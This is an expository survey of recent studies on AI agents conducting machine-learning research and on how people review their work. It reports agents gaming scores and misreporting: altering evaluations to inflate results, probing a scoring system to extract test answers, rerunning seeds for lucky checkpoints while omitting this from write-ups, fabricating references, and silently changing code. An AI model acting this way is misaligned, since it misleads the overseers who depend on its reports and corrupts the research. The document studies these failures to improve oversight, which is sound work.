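*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies the size of the task given to an agent. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, takes the code of four published papers and removes between one and five important functions. The agent reads the paper without its numerical results, rewrites the missing functions and runs the experiments. It passes if every result is within 5% of the original code's result.

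Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Kim and colleagues tried, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one missing function and 9.6% of those with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none. If success on each function were independent, the pass rate with two missing would be 0.365², or 13.3%, so compounding again explains most of the drop. The other three models also fell below the rate expected under independence. This shortfall could be a sign of entanglement, but tasks with two missing functions also had more results to match, and the study used at most 100 tasks at each level.

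They also compared an agent that chose its own steps with a fixed sequence: find the relevant text and code, fill in the missing function, then run the experiment.

| Model | Fixed steps | Free to choose each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The free agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, but many of them then repaired the code, which the fixed sequence didn't allow. The gap was much smaller for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. Its two percentages match 10 and 12 successes out of 36, so the difference may be only two tasks. The result counts against pipelines that can't return to an earlier stage, but A-MLE can.

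All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are well out of date. But the drop in scores from parts of a task to the whole task has persisted. In the Google debugging test, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate also fell faster as the number of bugs grew than it would have if the bugs were independent.

### Six agents and four research ideas

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried a staged pipeline on new questions, whereas benchmarks start from questions already answered. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned the experiments, judged the results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments. Four ideas went through the pipeline, and three failed during implementation or evaluation.

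One failed idea combined a planner, which searches a tree of possible actions, with a model that predicts what each action will do. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop sent it whole batches. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. The coding agent then replaced the tree search, which was the point of the experiment, with a simpler standard method. The evaluation agent detected the substitution. It also found that the test was too easy to distinguish the new method from the baseline, since both had perfect safety records.

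Another attempt started from a bad plan, which was to train on fixed recordings of random behaviour even though the baseline method, Dreamer, has to learn from its own actions. While rewriting Dreamer, the coding agent then replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part that estimates future rewards learned nothing. Later stages produced plots and scores from this broken model, and only the final evaluation established that the baseline was performing 95% below its published level. Checking after the implementation stage whether the baseline reproduced its known score would have stopped the project much earlier.

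The successful project depended on changing the approved hypothesis, which was the output of an earlier stage. It began with a proposed method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The method worked badly, so the revision agent changed the question to why it failed. If the hypothesis had been fixed once approved, the project would have ended with a failed detector. The paper about the failure was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

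Trehan and Chopra recommend splitting coding into modular tasks, writing code separately from running it, and verifying every stage. They also advise evaluators to read the raw results, because agents that relied on earlier summaries repeated the false claims of success in them. They did not test this advice in a controlled comparison. They had only four ideas, and they picked the last partly because it looked easy to carry out. Newer models might avoid many of the coding mistakes.

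### Verification at every stage

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the company Sakana AI that does verify each stage. For every idea, one agent reads the earlier results but can't run anything. It writes a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions a valid experiment must meet. Software rejects the document if any part is missing. A second agent then writes and tests the code within a fixed budget.

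The system checks whether the result meets every condition in the rubric and, separately, whether the program is correct and scores higher than the best so far. A program can therefore become the new best without meeting the whole rubric. Once the search ends, the system freezes the winning program and runs ablations, each limited to a single change. Another agent checks the claims in the finished paper against the data.

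In one trial, the system improved the training of a small mathematics model. The best program from its search scored 68% on the test questions, compared with 47.8% for the starting program. But some settings that did well in the search made training diverge when the researchers repeated it, so passing a stage's test once did not guarantee that a setting would work again.

The choice of underlying agent exposed weaknesses in the specification. OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions so strictly that it never retuned the settings after changing the training algorithm, which limited its progress. Because the best settings can depend on the algorithm, a good new algorithm may look poor with the old settings.

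Agents built on another model, Kimi K3, had the opposite problem. In two of three runs, they changed the evaluation so that the mathematics model answered each question several times and submitted its most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions were to improve the training, but neither they nor the rubric required the evaluation to stay the same. The altered programs passed both automatic tests, and the researchers found them only in a manual audit. Freezing the evaluation code, as the physics paper recommends for key metrics, would probably have prevented these changes.

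Agents can also write the specifications, but not yet reliably. The Agentic Scientist can turn a short brief into a starting program, scoring programs and a set of rules for a simple task such as packing circles into a square. On larger tasks, the pieces it produces may not fit together. People prepared the five tasks in the system's main evaluation by hand.

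## Choosing the next experiment

Fixed stages organise a single experiment, but somebody still has to decide what to do when it ends. Suppose the sycophancy team has now trained models with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 polite corrections, and the models accept 34, 33, 32 and 33% of the false statements, respectively. The team can continue, change direction, return to an earlier idea or stop.

| Decision | Example | What the person deciding needs to know |
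|---|---|---|
| Continue | Try 5,000 corrections | The recent scores and the run-to-run variance |
| Change direction | Write the corrections in a different style | What the team has varied so far, and how much difference it made |
| Return | Retest the smaller learning rate | Why the team dropped it, and what has changed since |
| Stop | Report the result as it stands | How good a result the project needs, and what another week might add |

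The four scores together suggest that the number of corrections hardly matters in this range, so testing a fifth value would probably waste a run. Someone who saw only the last two scores would instead think the latest run was a slight setback. But scores alone cannot show whether the smaller learning rate is worth trying again.

The choice of the next experiment can be written in a sentence, so it has the short output of a good subtask. But it isn't self-contained, because whoever makes it has to know the history, including the failures. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a 2026 case study, describes one way to keep a record of failed experiments. An agent ran about 150 jobs over ten weeks, and for each rejected hypothesis it undid the code changes but kept the hypothesis in a log.

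### How people and agents change course

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how people choose their next experiment on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. They collected 4,465 public code histories from 134 competitions. Each history is a series of saved versions, many with scores.

On seven of the competitions, they compared 430 human histories with runs by two agents. Codex edits one working copy of the program, while MLEvolve grows a tree of alternative programs and keeps several branches going at once. Both agents used a small model, gpt-5.4-mini.

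Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a change of direction if it replaced the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People changed direction on 25% of edits, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%. The researchers rated each of the three versions after a change +1 if the score improved and −1 if it got worse. People averaged +0.089 per version and MLEvolve −0.008, so MLEvolve's many changes brought no net improvement.

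The figure for Codex depends on how it is calculated. Pooling the edits from its twelve-hour runs gives only 2.8%, and the six longest runs range from 1.6% to 4.8%. Two runs with seven and eight edits have rates of about 60%, but every long run was far below the human rate.

Agents and people differed even more in how often they returned to old ideas. A version counted as a return if it was more like an earlier version than like the one just before it, and the work in between was different. Among top competitors, 9% of eligible versions were returns, and 78% of those returns led to a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never did in 344. At the top competitors' rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times.

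After its score fell, Codex recovered 89% of the time, compared with 79% for top competitors. It did this by adjusting its current program and almost never by returning to an approach it had dropped.

The measure may be unfair to MLEvolve. Yan and colleagues treat each path through its tree as a separate history, so going back to extend an old branch starts a new path and doesn't count as a return.

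The comparison was also unequal because the agents had twelve hours, while people could work on a competition for weeks, with their own tools and ideas from other people's public code. The human histories leave out private work, and a stronger model than gpt-5.4-mini might make different choices. The results therefore describe two particular agents and may not apply to others. Yan and colleagues think better design could fix both problems, and they suggest giving agents a searchable record of their earlier work and a controller that decides when to change direction.

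### What a planning prompt changed

A standing instruction lets a person influence every choice without reading the history. Yan and colleagues tested this by giving Codex about 1,000 tokens of advice based on human practice, with a reminder every 30 minutes. The advice included starting from a small working program, combining several models early and not adjusting the same kind of setting five times in a row.

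Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and the changes in the other two were within the noise. In all five, Codex did worse when it got reminders without the planning advice, so the advice itself seems to have helped.

Some of the gain probably came from rescuing runs that had barely worked. In one competition, where guessing would score 0.5, the score rose from 0.545 to 0.877. In another, it rose from 0.023 to 0.781. Each competition had only one or two runs with the prompt, so these figures are rough.

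People switched their main kind of work, such as preparing data or combining models, on 13 to 14% of steps. Codex did so on about 7% of steps without the prompt and 2.2% with it. Good general advice can improve an agent's experiments without making it better at judging when to try something else.

### Letting the score decide

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program replaces part of the human decision with a simple rule. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program's agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures the result on held-out data. The program keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise.

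Deciding whether to keep an edit this way requires only two numbers, so nobody has to read the history. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026). If the metric is too slow or compute-intensive, a more efficient proxy may be enough, such as the score of a smaller network.

The rule can miss improvements that need two changes at once. Suppose each of two changes lowers the score by one point on its own, but together they raise it by three. The program rejects each change when it is tried alone, so it finds the combination only if the agent proposes both at once. An agent that has a record of both failures and can explain them is more likely to do that.

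### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This task stands in for a central problem in alignment, which is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, without anyone approving their individual steps. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared findings and code with one another.

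The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a is its accuracy after training with the new method, then

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w).

A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the method works as well as correct labels. With invented accuracies of 60% for w and 80% for s, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

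Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved judging which of two chat replies was better, and they reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The difference is very large, but the conditions weren't equal. The people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had many more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would work only 112 hours in total. The agents could also submit predictions for the test questions unlimited times and see each score, so the 0.97 isn't a reliable measure of performance on unseen data.

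The researchers still helped choose the experiments by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. They also made slower progress and reached a lower final score.

More detailed guidance seemed to hurt agents' performance. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to full training run. Without one, they tended to run a small test of an uncertain assumption before committing to a full run. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents committed to them couldn't change course after early bad results. The researchers observed these patterns over many development runs but didn't test them at full scale.

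They also argue that whoever chooses the next experiment should read more than the scores. An idea may score badly only because its weight adjustments grew out of control. A search that uses only the score might abandon the idea, while an agent that reads the training log can correct the settings and try again. A person who has ten minutes to choose the next run from a table of results has the same limitation as the score-only search.

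### Gaming the score and transferring the methods

The agents found many ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's judgments unnecessary. They also tried many random seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.

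Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. For each of the five questions they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

A better check is to try the winning methods on new problems. The best one also worked on the mathematics and coding datasets. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on abilities the strong model lacked there. The researchers allowed new settings for these tests but no other changes to the methods.

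The researchers then tried one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of getting the model's own preferences was too simple, so a better version might still work.

Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing the solutions themselves would have. If so, the work meets the condition that checking must be quicker than doing, even though it was never split into short pieces. They expect that people's main task will become designing good evaluations. The agents that outperformed 28 people at fixing known alignment faults had a similar advantage, because people had specified the benchmarks in advance.

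These successes may not be typical. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI progress on optimisation problems are biased towards successes, and that the gains are hard to compare with human effort.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Chandran and colleagues used autoresearch on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, running more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. They report both failures and gains.

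One project represented each book as a list of numbers, so that books with similar numbers would make good recommendations. Its score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six closest books. An attempt took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. These are the best results at successive points in the project:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Engineers working by hand for four engineer-weeks | 3.79% |
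| One agent that could change only settings and model structure | 3.73% |
| One agent that could rewrite the whole training script | 4.17% |
| The same, plus an agent that repaired the code before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, plus a critic agent | 6.90% |

The critic stepped in only when the best score had risen by less than 8% of its value over five attempts. It read the history and wrote two to five sentences suggesting a different direction. In the most useful case, the main agent had spent five attempts combining the same compressed data in different ways. The critic wrote that the model wasn't the problem and that the agent should describe each book by the books people bought along with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three attempts, and later work on the same idea raised it to 6.90%.

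This comes close to making the choice of direction a short subtask. The critic didn't run the experiments, worked only occasionally, and wrote only a few sentences, but it still needed the history.

It is unclear how much the critic helped, because Chandran and colleagues introduced the setups one after another. Later setups could build on earlier discoveries, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain. The 6.90% figure also comes from the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' result.

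### People as the critic

Amazon's other project sorted books into groups and subgroups, and scored how similar the books in each group were. Each attempt took less than an hour on one GPU, and a person changed the direction between runs. The agent made the biggest improvement in the first phase, raising the score from 0.348 to 0.691 by finding a better model structure. The person then asked for more data and purer genres, which left the score at 0.692. Using only the books' content lowered it to 0.633, and adding customers' behaviour raised it to 0.735.

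A person who reads the history can still choose badly. One of the three human changes of direction made the score worse, although Chandran and colleagues think it helped to rule out an option.

The agent tested training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failure and ruled out trying it again. Keeping a record of failed experiments is therefore not enough if the agent can still conclude that another attempt will turn out differently.

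The agent also raised the score by making the groups so small that many of the deepest ones contained a single book. People then added a limit and other measures of quality. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three main targets at once. A person concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a further processing step outside the model. The agent couldn't have added this step because it was only allowed to change the model and its settings.

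But agents sometimes look beyond the score. In the first project, the main agent noticed that 83% of the books had no representation because the purchase data didn't cover them. The agent built a fallback based on their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, but it had access to statistics that revealed the gap.

### Finding a new method

In the examples so far, agents could often make progress through many small improvements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents must invent a training method as good as SDPO, which comes from a recent paper they haven't seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

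Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable found no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods.

When they failed to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical runs and benefited from the luckiest results. This can make a useless method look good. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of ten identical runs will be about 3.1 points above the true average, and the best of twenty about 3.7. Both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

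Fable 5.1, a newer model, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results, even though its training data probably included the SDPO paper. The method is known to work, so either the implementation was faulty or the model stopped too early. GPT-6 Astra did better by building on part of SDPO, but its results also fell short of the original's.

InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, so 15% isn't a general measure of how well agents do research. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

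In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran a similar test with five papers and an older model, GPT-5. They removed each paper's new method but kept the data, the scoring code and the methods it had outperformed. The agent beat the best of those methods in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

The agent's progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and another twelve hours didn't help. It tended to settle on one approach early and keep adjusting it. In more than 20 runs on one problem, all the proposed methods followed the same basic recipe under different names.

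When Garikaparthi and colleagues described the paper's winning idea to the agent, the agent still didn't beat the older methods, so poor choices weren't the only obstacle. In one run, the method's central generator never produced any data, so the final score was little evidence of whether the idea worked. Someone deciding whether to drop that direction would have needed to know that the generator had failed.

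### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differed from earlier data.

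Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for GPUs. Both completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little human help. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did badly at deciding when to change course. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests on narrow or artificial data. They never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

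The agent working on tabular data tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data. When they failed, it argued that no such method would work. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left, so it could have tried a stronger test or another idea.

The agents had plenty of warning, since their own AI reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have restarted the project with a new agent that had none of the old context, but they rarely did. Each finished with more than half its model budget unused.

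A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but it used up its model budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test its preferred solution at a larger scale.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have led them to report a negative result instead of admitting that they had no result. Even so, the agents abandoned ideas on weak evidence, which can be seen in the logs and doesn't depend on the reviewers' scores.

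### When a person needs to choose

A fixed score doesn't guarantee good choices, since agents also had one in InnovationEval and ResearchGym and sometimes chose badly. The weak-to-strong task also benefited from training runs of less than two hours and a lot of room for improvement, from 0.23 to 1. On one ResearchGym problem, by contrast, the older method was already 86.8% accurate and the paper's new method reached only 88.0%. A gap this small leaves few easy gains, and noise can hide real ones.

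The evidence supports letting agents choose their own experiments when the score is easy to measure, has room to improve and reflects what people want. People still have to choose the initial directions, watch for agents gaming the score and test the best result on fresh data. Approving each experiment would add little, because people can usually spot a bad choice from the next score, before it wastes much effort.

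Without a trusted score, somebody has to judge whether a failed test disproves an idea or was just a poor test. The agents in the case studies judged this badly, and their mistakes affected everything that followed. A person could usefully make this judgment, but only after reading what the agent tried and how well. As with Amazon's critic, it makes sense to involve the person only when progress stalls, because reading the history before every experiment would take too long.

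The sycophancy team could let an agent work overnight to reduce how often the model accepts false statements while keeping its accuracy on ordinary questions above 70%. But a model could do well on both measures and still contradict people who are right. The team would have to add a score for accepting true statements before starting the agent, or check for this problem before accepting the result.

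## What a human reviewer can catch

Suppose the sycophancy team's agent stops at a checkpoint and reports that, on a new test set, the baseline accepts 41% of the false statements and the agent's latest model accepts 12%. A reviewer must then approve the result, send it back or end the project. The checkpoint helps only if the reviewer can tell a sound result from a flawed one.

### Inside one checkpoint

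The reviewer typically has a code change, a log, a plot and the agent's summary. For a small experiment, going through them might take a little over half an hour (the times here are illustrative):

| Material | Time | What the reviewer can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change of 150 lines | 20 minutes | The code does what the agent intended | Whether this version produced the results |
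| Log | 10 minutes | The runs finished, and with which settings | Whether the settings and data suited the question |
| Plot of the loss | 1 minute | Training was stable | What the model learned |
| Summary | 5 minutes | The conclusion follows from the numbers given | Anything the agent left out |

The first gap matters even for published work. Some conferences ask volunteers to check that a paper's code runs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that this check shows the code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper, which may come from a different, luckier run. A harness can close this gap by saving the exact version of the code with every result.

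The other gaps are harder to close. Suppose the agent made 2,000 examples by wording each of 500 false statements in four ways. It shuffled them, trained on 90% and tested on the rest. The code is short, standard and correct. The loss falls smoothly on both the training and the test examples, so the plot looks healthy too.

But almost every test example has another wording of the same statement in the training data, because the chance that all three of its other wordings also landed in the test set is about 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The model may have memorised that these 500 statements are false, and it might still accept 33% of new ones. To test what the team wanted to know, the agent should have kept all four wordings of each statement on the same side of the split.

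A reviewer could spot this within minutes by sorting the data file by topic. But the code and the plot would give them no reason to sort it, because neither shows that the examples come in groups of four.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, studied which faults are visible in finished work. They wrote eight small study packages, planted one fault in a copy of each, and showed the packages to 18 AI judges. At least 16 judges flagged each fault that contradicted something else in the package, such as a broad claim beside narrow evidence. The judges almost never flagged omissions. Only two flagged a missing statement of how the data had been split and grouped, and one flagged a missing results file.

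The judges didn't approve any of the faulty packages. They often declined to decide, as their instructions allowed, but they did this even more often with the sound ones. Eight home-made examples can't show how common such faults are, but the explanation applies to people as well as AI. Without seeing the plan, nobody can tell whether a package that lacks a results file is complete, because one plan may require the file and another may make it optional.

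### How many errors people notice

In controlled trials of scientific peer review, researchers gave reviewers manuscripts with deliberately inserted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors, and that training helped little.

In the earlier 50-step example, five checks by a reviewer who catches 80% of bad blocks raise the chance of success from 36% to 80%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the chance rises to 48%. Reviewers with access to code and logs may do better than people reading a manuscript.

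*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people check an AI agent's work. The agent used a web browser to answer questions, and its interface, Magentic-UI, displayed every step with screenshots and summaries. The paper reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Half the participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

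The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though each design came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display with links to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The averages they report imply these counts:

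| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. It made them faster at catching the ones they did find, but also more confident when they missed one. Accuracy improved only because people no longer rejected two correct answers.

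The sample is small, and the questions were not about machine learning. A researcher checking an experiment would know the subject better but might not be able to look up the answer, whereas these participants could find it in a browser. The study is a warning about summaries in particular, because a list of satisfied requirements could easily have accompanied the 12% result.

### Whether checking wears people out

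According to the earlier formula for the best interval between checks, a less reliable reviewer should check more often. One reason to doubt this advice is that constant checking may itself make people less reliable (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

One concern about human review is that someone who approves an agent's actions all day, and seldom finds a problem, begins to approve them without reading closely. Reviewers who no longer write the code or run the experiments also get little practice at either and lose track of what is happening in the project. The better the agent becomes, the less prepared its overseer is for the rare serious mistake, a pattern Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. If developers then train the agent on its overseer's approvals, careless approvals can shape its future behaviour.

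Mitchell and colleagues draw support from decades of research on automation and from newer studies of people using AI. In the most relevant study, experienced software developers overseeing coding agents took two shortcuts to save time. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who took either shortcut would miss the faulty split.

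Some of the evidence is weaker, such as developers' own accounts of boredom and early findings about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. It makes the decline plausible for researchers who check experiments, but can't show how fast it would happen.

Even a slight decline would matter. In the 50-step example, checking after every step was slightly better than checking after every ten, provided the reviewer caught 80% of bad work either way. If checking after every step lowers that share below about 78%, it does worse than checking after every ten. If the share falls to 50%, the project succeeds only 60% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. A team could also schedule fewer checks and take more care over each.

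### What goes back to the agent

A reviewer who finds a problem has to decide how much to explain. Writing "Rejected" takes a second and writing "The test set contains rewordings of the training examples" takes ten, but that problem may take an hour to discover.

Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RECODE-H*, measured how much the extra detail helps. They collected 102 tasks from published research, in which an AI model had to write a missing part of a project's code. After each failed attempt the model received feedback, for up to ten rounds. The feedback came in five levels, each adding to the one before. These are the shares of tasks that three of the seven models solved:

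| Feedback after a failed attempt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test results and error log | 29.4% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| A short description of the error | 45.1% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| The reason for the error | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| Instructions for fixing it, in words | 63.7% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| The correct code | 71.6% | 70.6% | 48.0% |

Miao and colleagues emphasise that the first step, from a bare log to a short description, often helps most. That was true for three of their seven models, including GPT-5, while the other four gained most from receiving the correct code.

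OpenAI's o4-mini gave all the feedback in the benchmark, although the benchmark's full title refers to human feedback. The model could see the original researchers' code. A person reviewing new research has no such code to consult, so their explanations will sometimes be wrong. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much each kind of feedback could help these 2025 models.

Few of the errors were coding mistakes. Among GPT-5's errors, 34% came from misunderstanding the paper or the instructions and 50% from missing knowledge or context. A reviewer who has that context can supply it in a sentence, which is another reason to keep the same reviewer throughout a project.

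### Reading a paper and opening its files

Some teams review only the finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this misses. In a setup called ResearchArena, three agents each carried out 39 computer science projects, from idea to finished paper. An AI reviewer scored the 117 papers from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and results, and two of the researchers inspected each one.

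| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone, out of 10 | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers could see the files | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Papers that contradicted their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers whose experiments were too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When scored on the text alone, Claude Code's papers did about as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and led Codex's by 0.52 points. When the files were included, the lead over Codex fell to 0.09 points. Some papers reported numbers that didn't match the saved results, and others described parts of a method that weren't in the code. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run.

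Scores may have dropped partly because the second group of reviewers was stricter. The contradictions are firmer evidence because anyone can compare a number in a paper with the number in a file. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

Newer agents report their work more accurately. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted 15 research problems. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers that passed every integrity check, GPT-5.6 Sol produced six, Claude Opus 5.5 produced four, and the other six agents produced none. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) breaks integrity failures down by type. GPT-6 Astra failed none of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, and Opus 5.5 failed 28%. Typical mismatches were small, such as 400 passes through the training data in the paper but 320 in the logs.

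Even so, only one of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown* was complete, and none met the scientific standard for its problem. As agents get better at reporting what they did, reviewers will find fewer errors by comparing papers with files. They will still have to judge whether the experiment was worth doing and what its results mean.

### Whether rerunning the code settles it

In a much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, 936 agents from 35 laboratories did research for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the reviewing went.

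The journal's AI referees at first read only the text, at a cost of under four cents per review. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected papers described the limitation, and the referees couldn't tell disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones. An objection from these referees was therefore almost no evidence that a paper was broken.

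A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had some sense of which criticisms mattered, but only running the scripts showed which were right.

Reading the code also exposed problems. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's AI editor looked at the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. With the leak removed, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

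Checks that ran code were dependable for one kind of question, whether a reported number matches the data behind it. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved outputs, they confirmed every claim they tested. But the sycophancy team's 12% would also pass this check, because the model did accept 12% of those statements.

The agents were much worse at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in an AI's ability to improve itself. A person who knew the service would probably have recognised the error messages at once.

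Somebody also has to check that the rerun was faithful to the original code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and finds problems that human reviewers often overlook. The agent was instructed to copy the code exactly, but it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without reporting it. Software can detect these changes by comparing the copy with the original. AI checkers that only read long logs often can't locate the first mistake.

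### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Even checking every piece perfectly may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely a new AI model is to be scheming. Researchers would build this estimate from many results. If those results share an assumption, as the ten papers in the earlier example did, it can change the final estimate greatly.

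Suppose researchers initially think the new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each of ten papers describes a different test, which 90% of honest models and 30% of scheming models would pass. If the tests are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is honest. If the new model passes all ten, the odds rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1.

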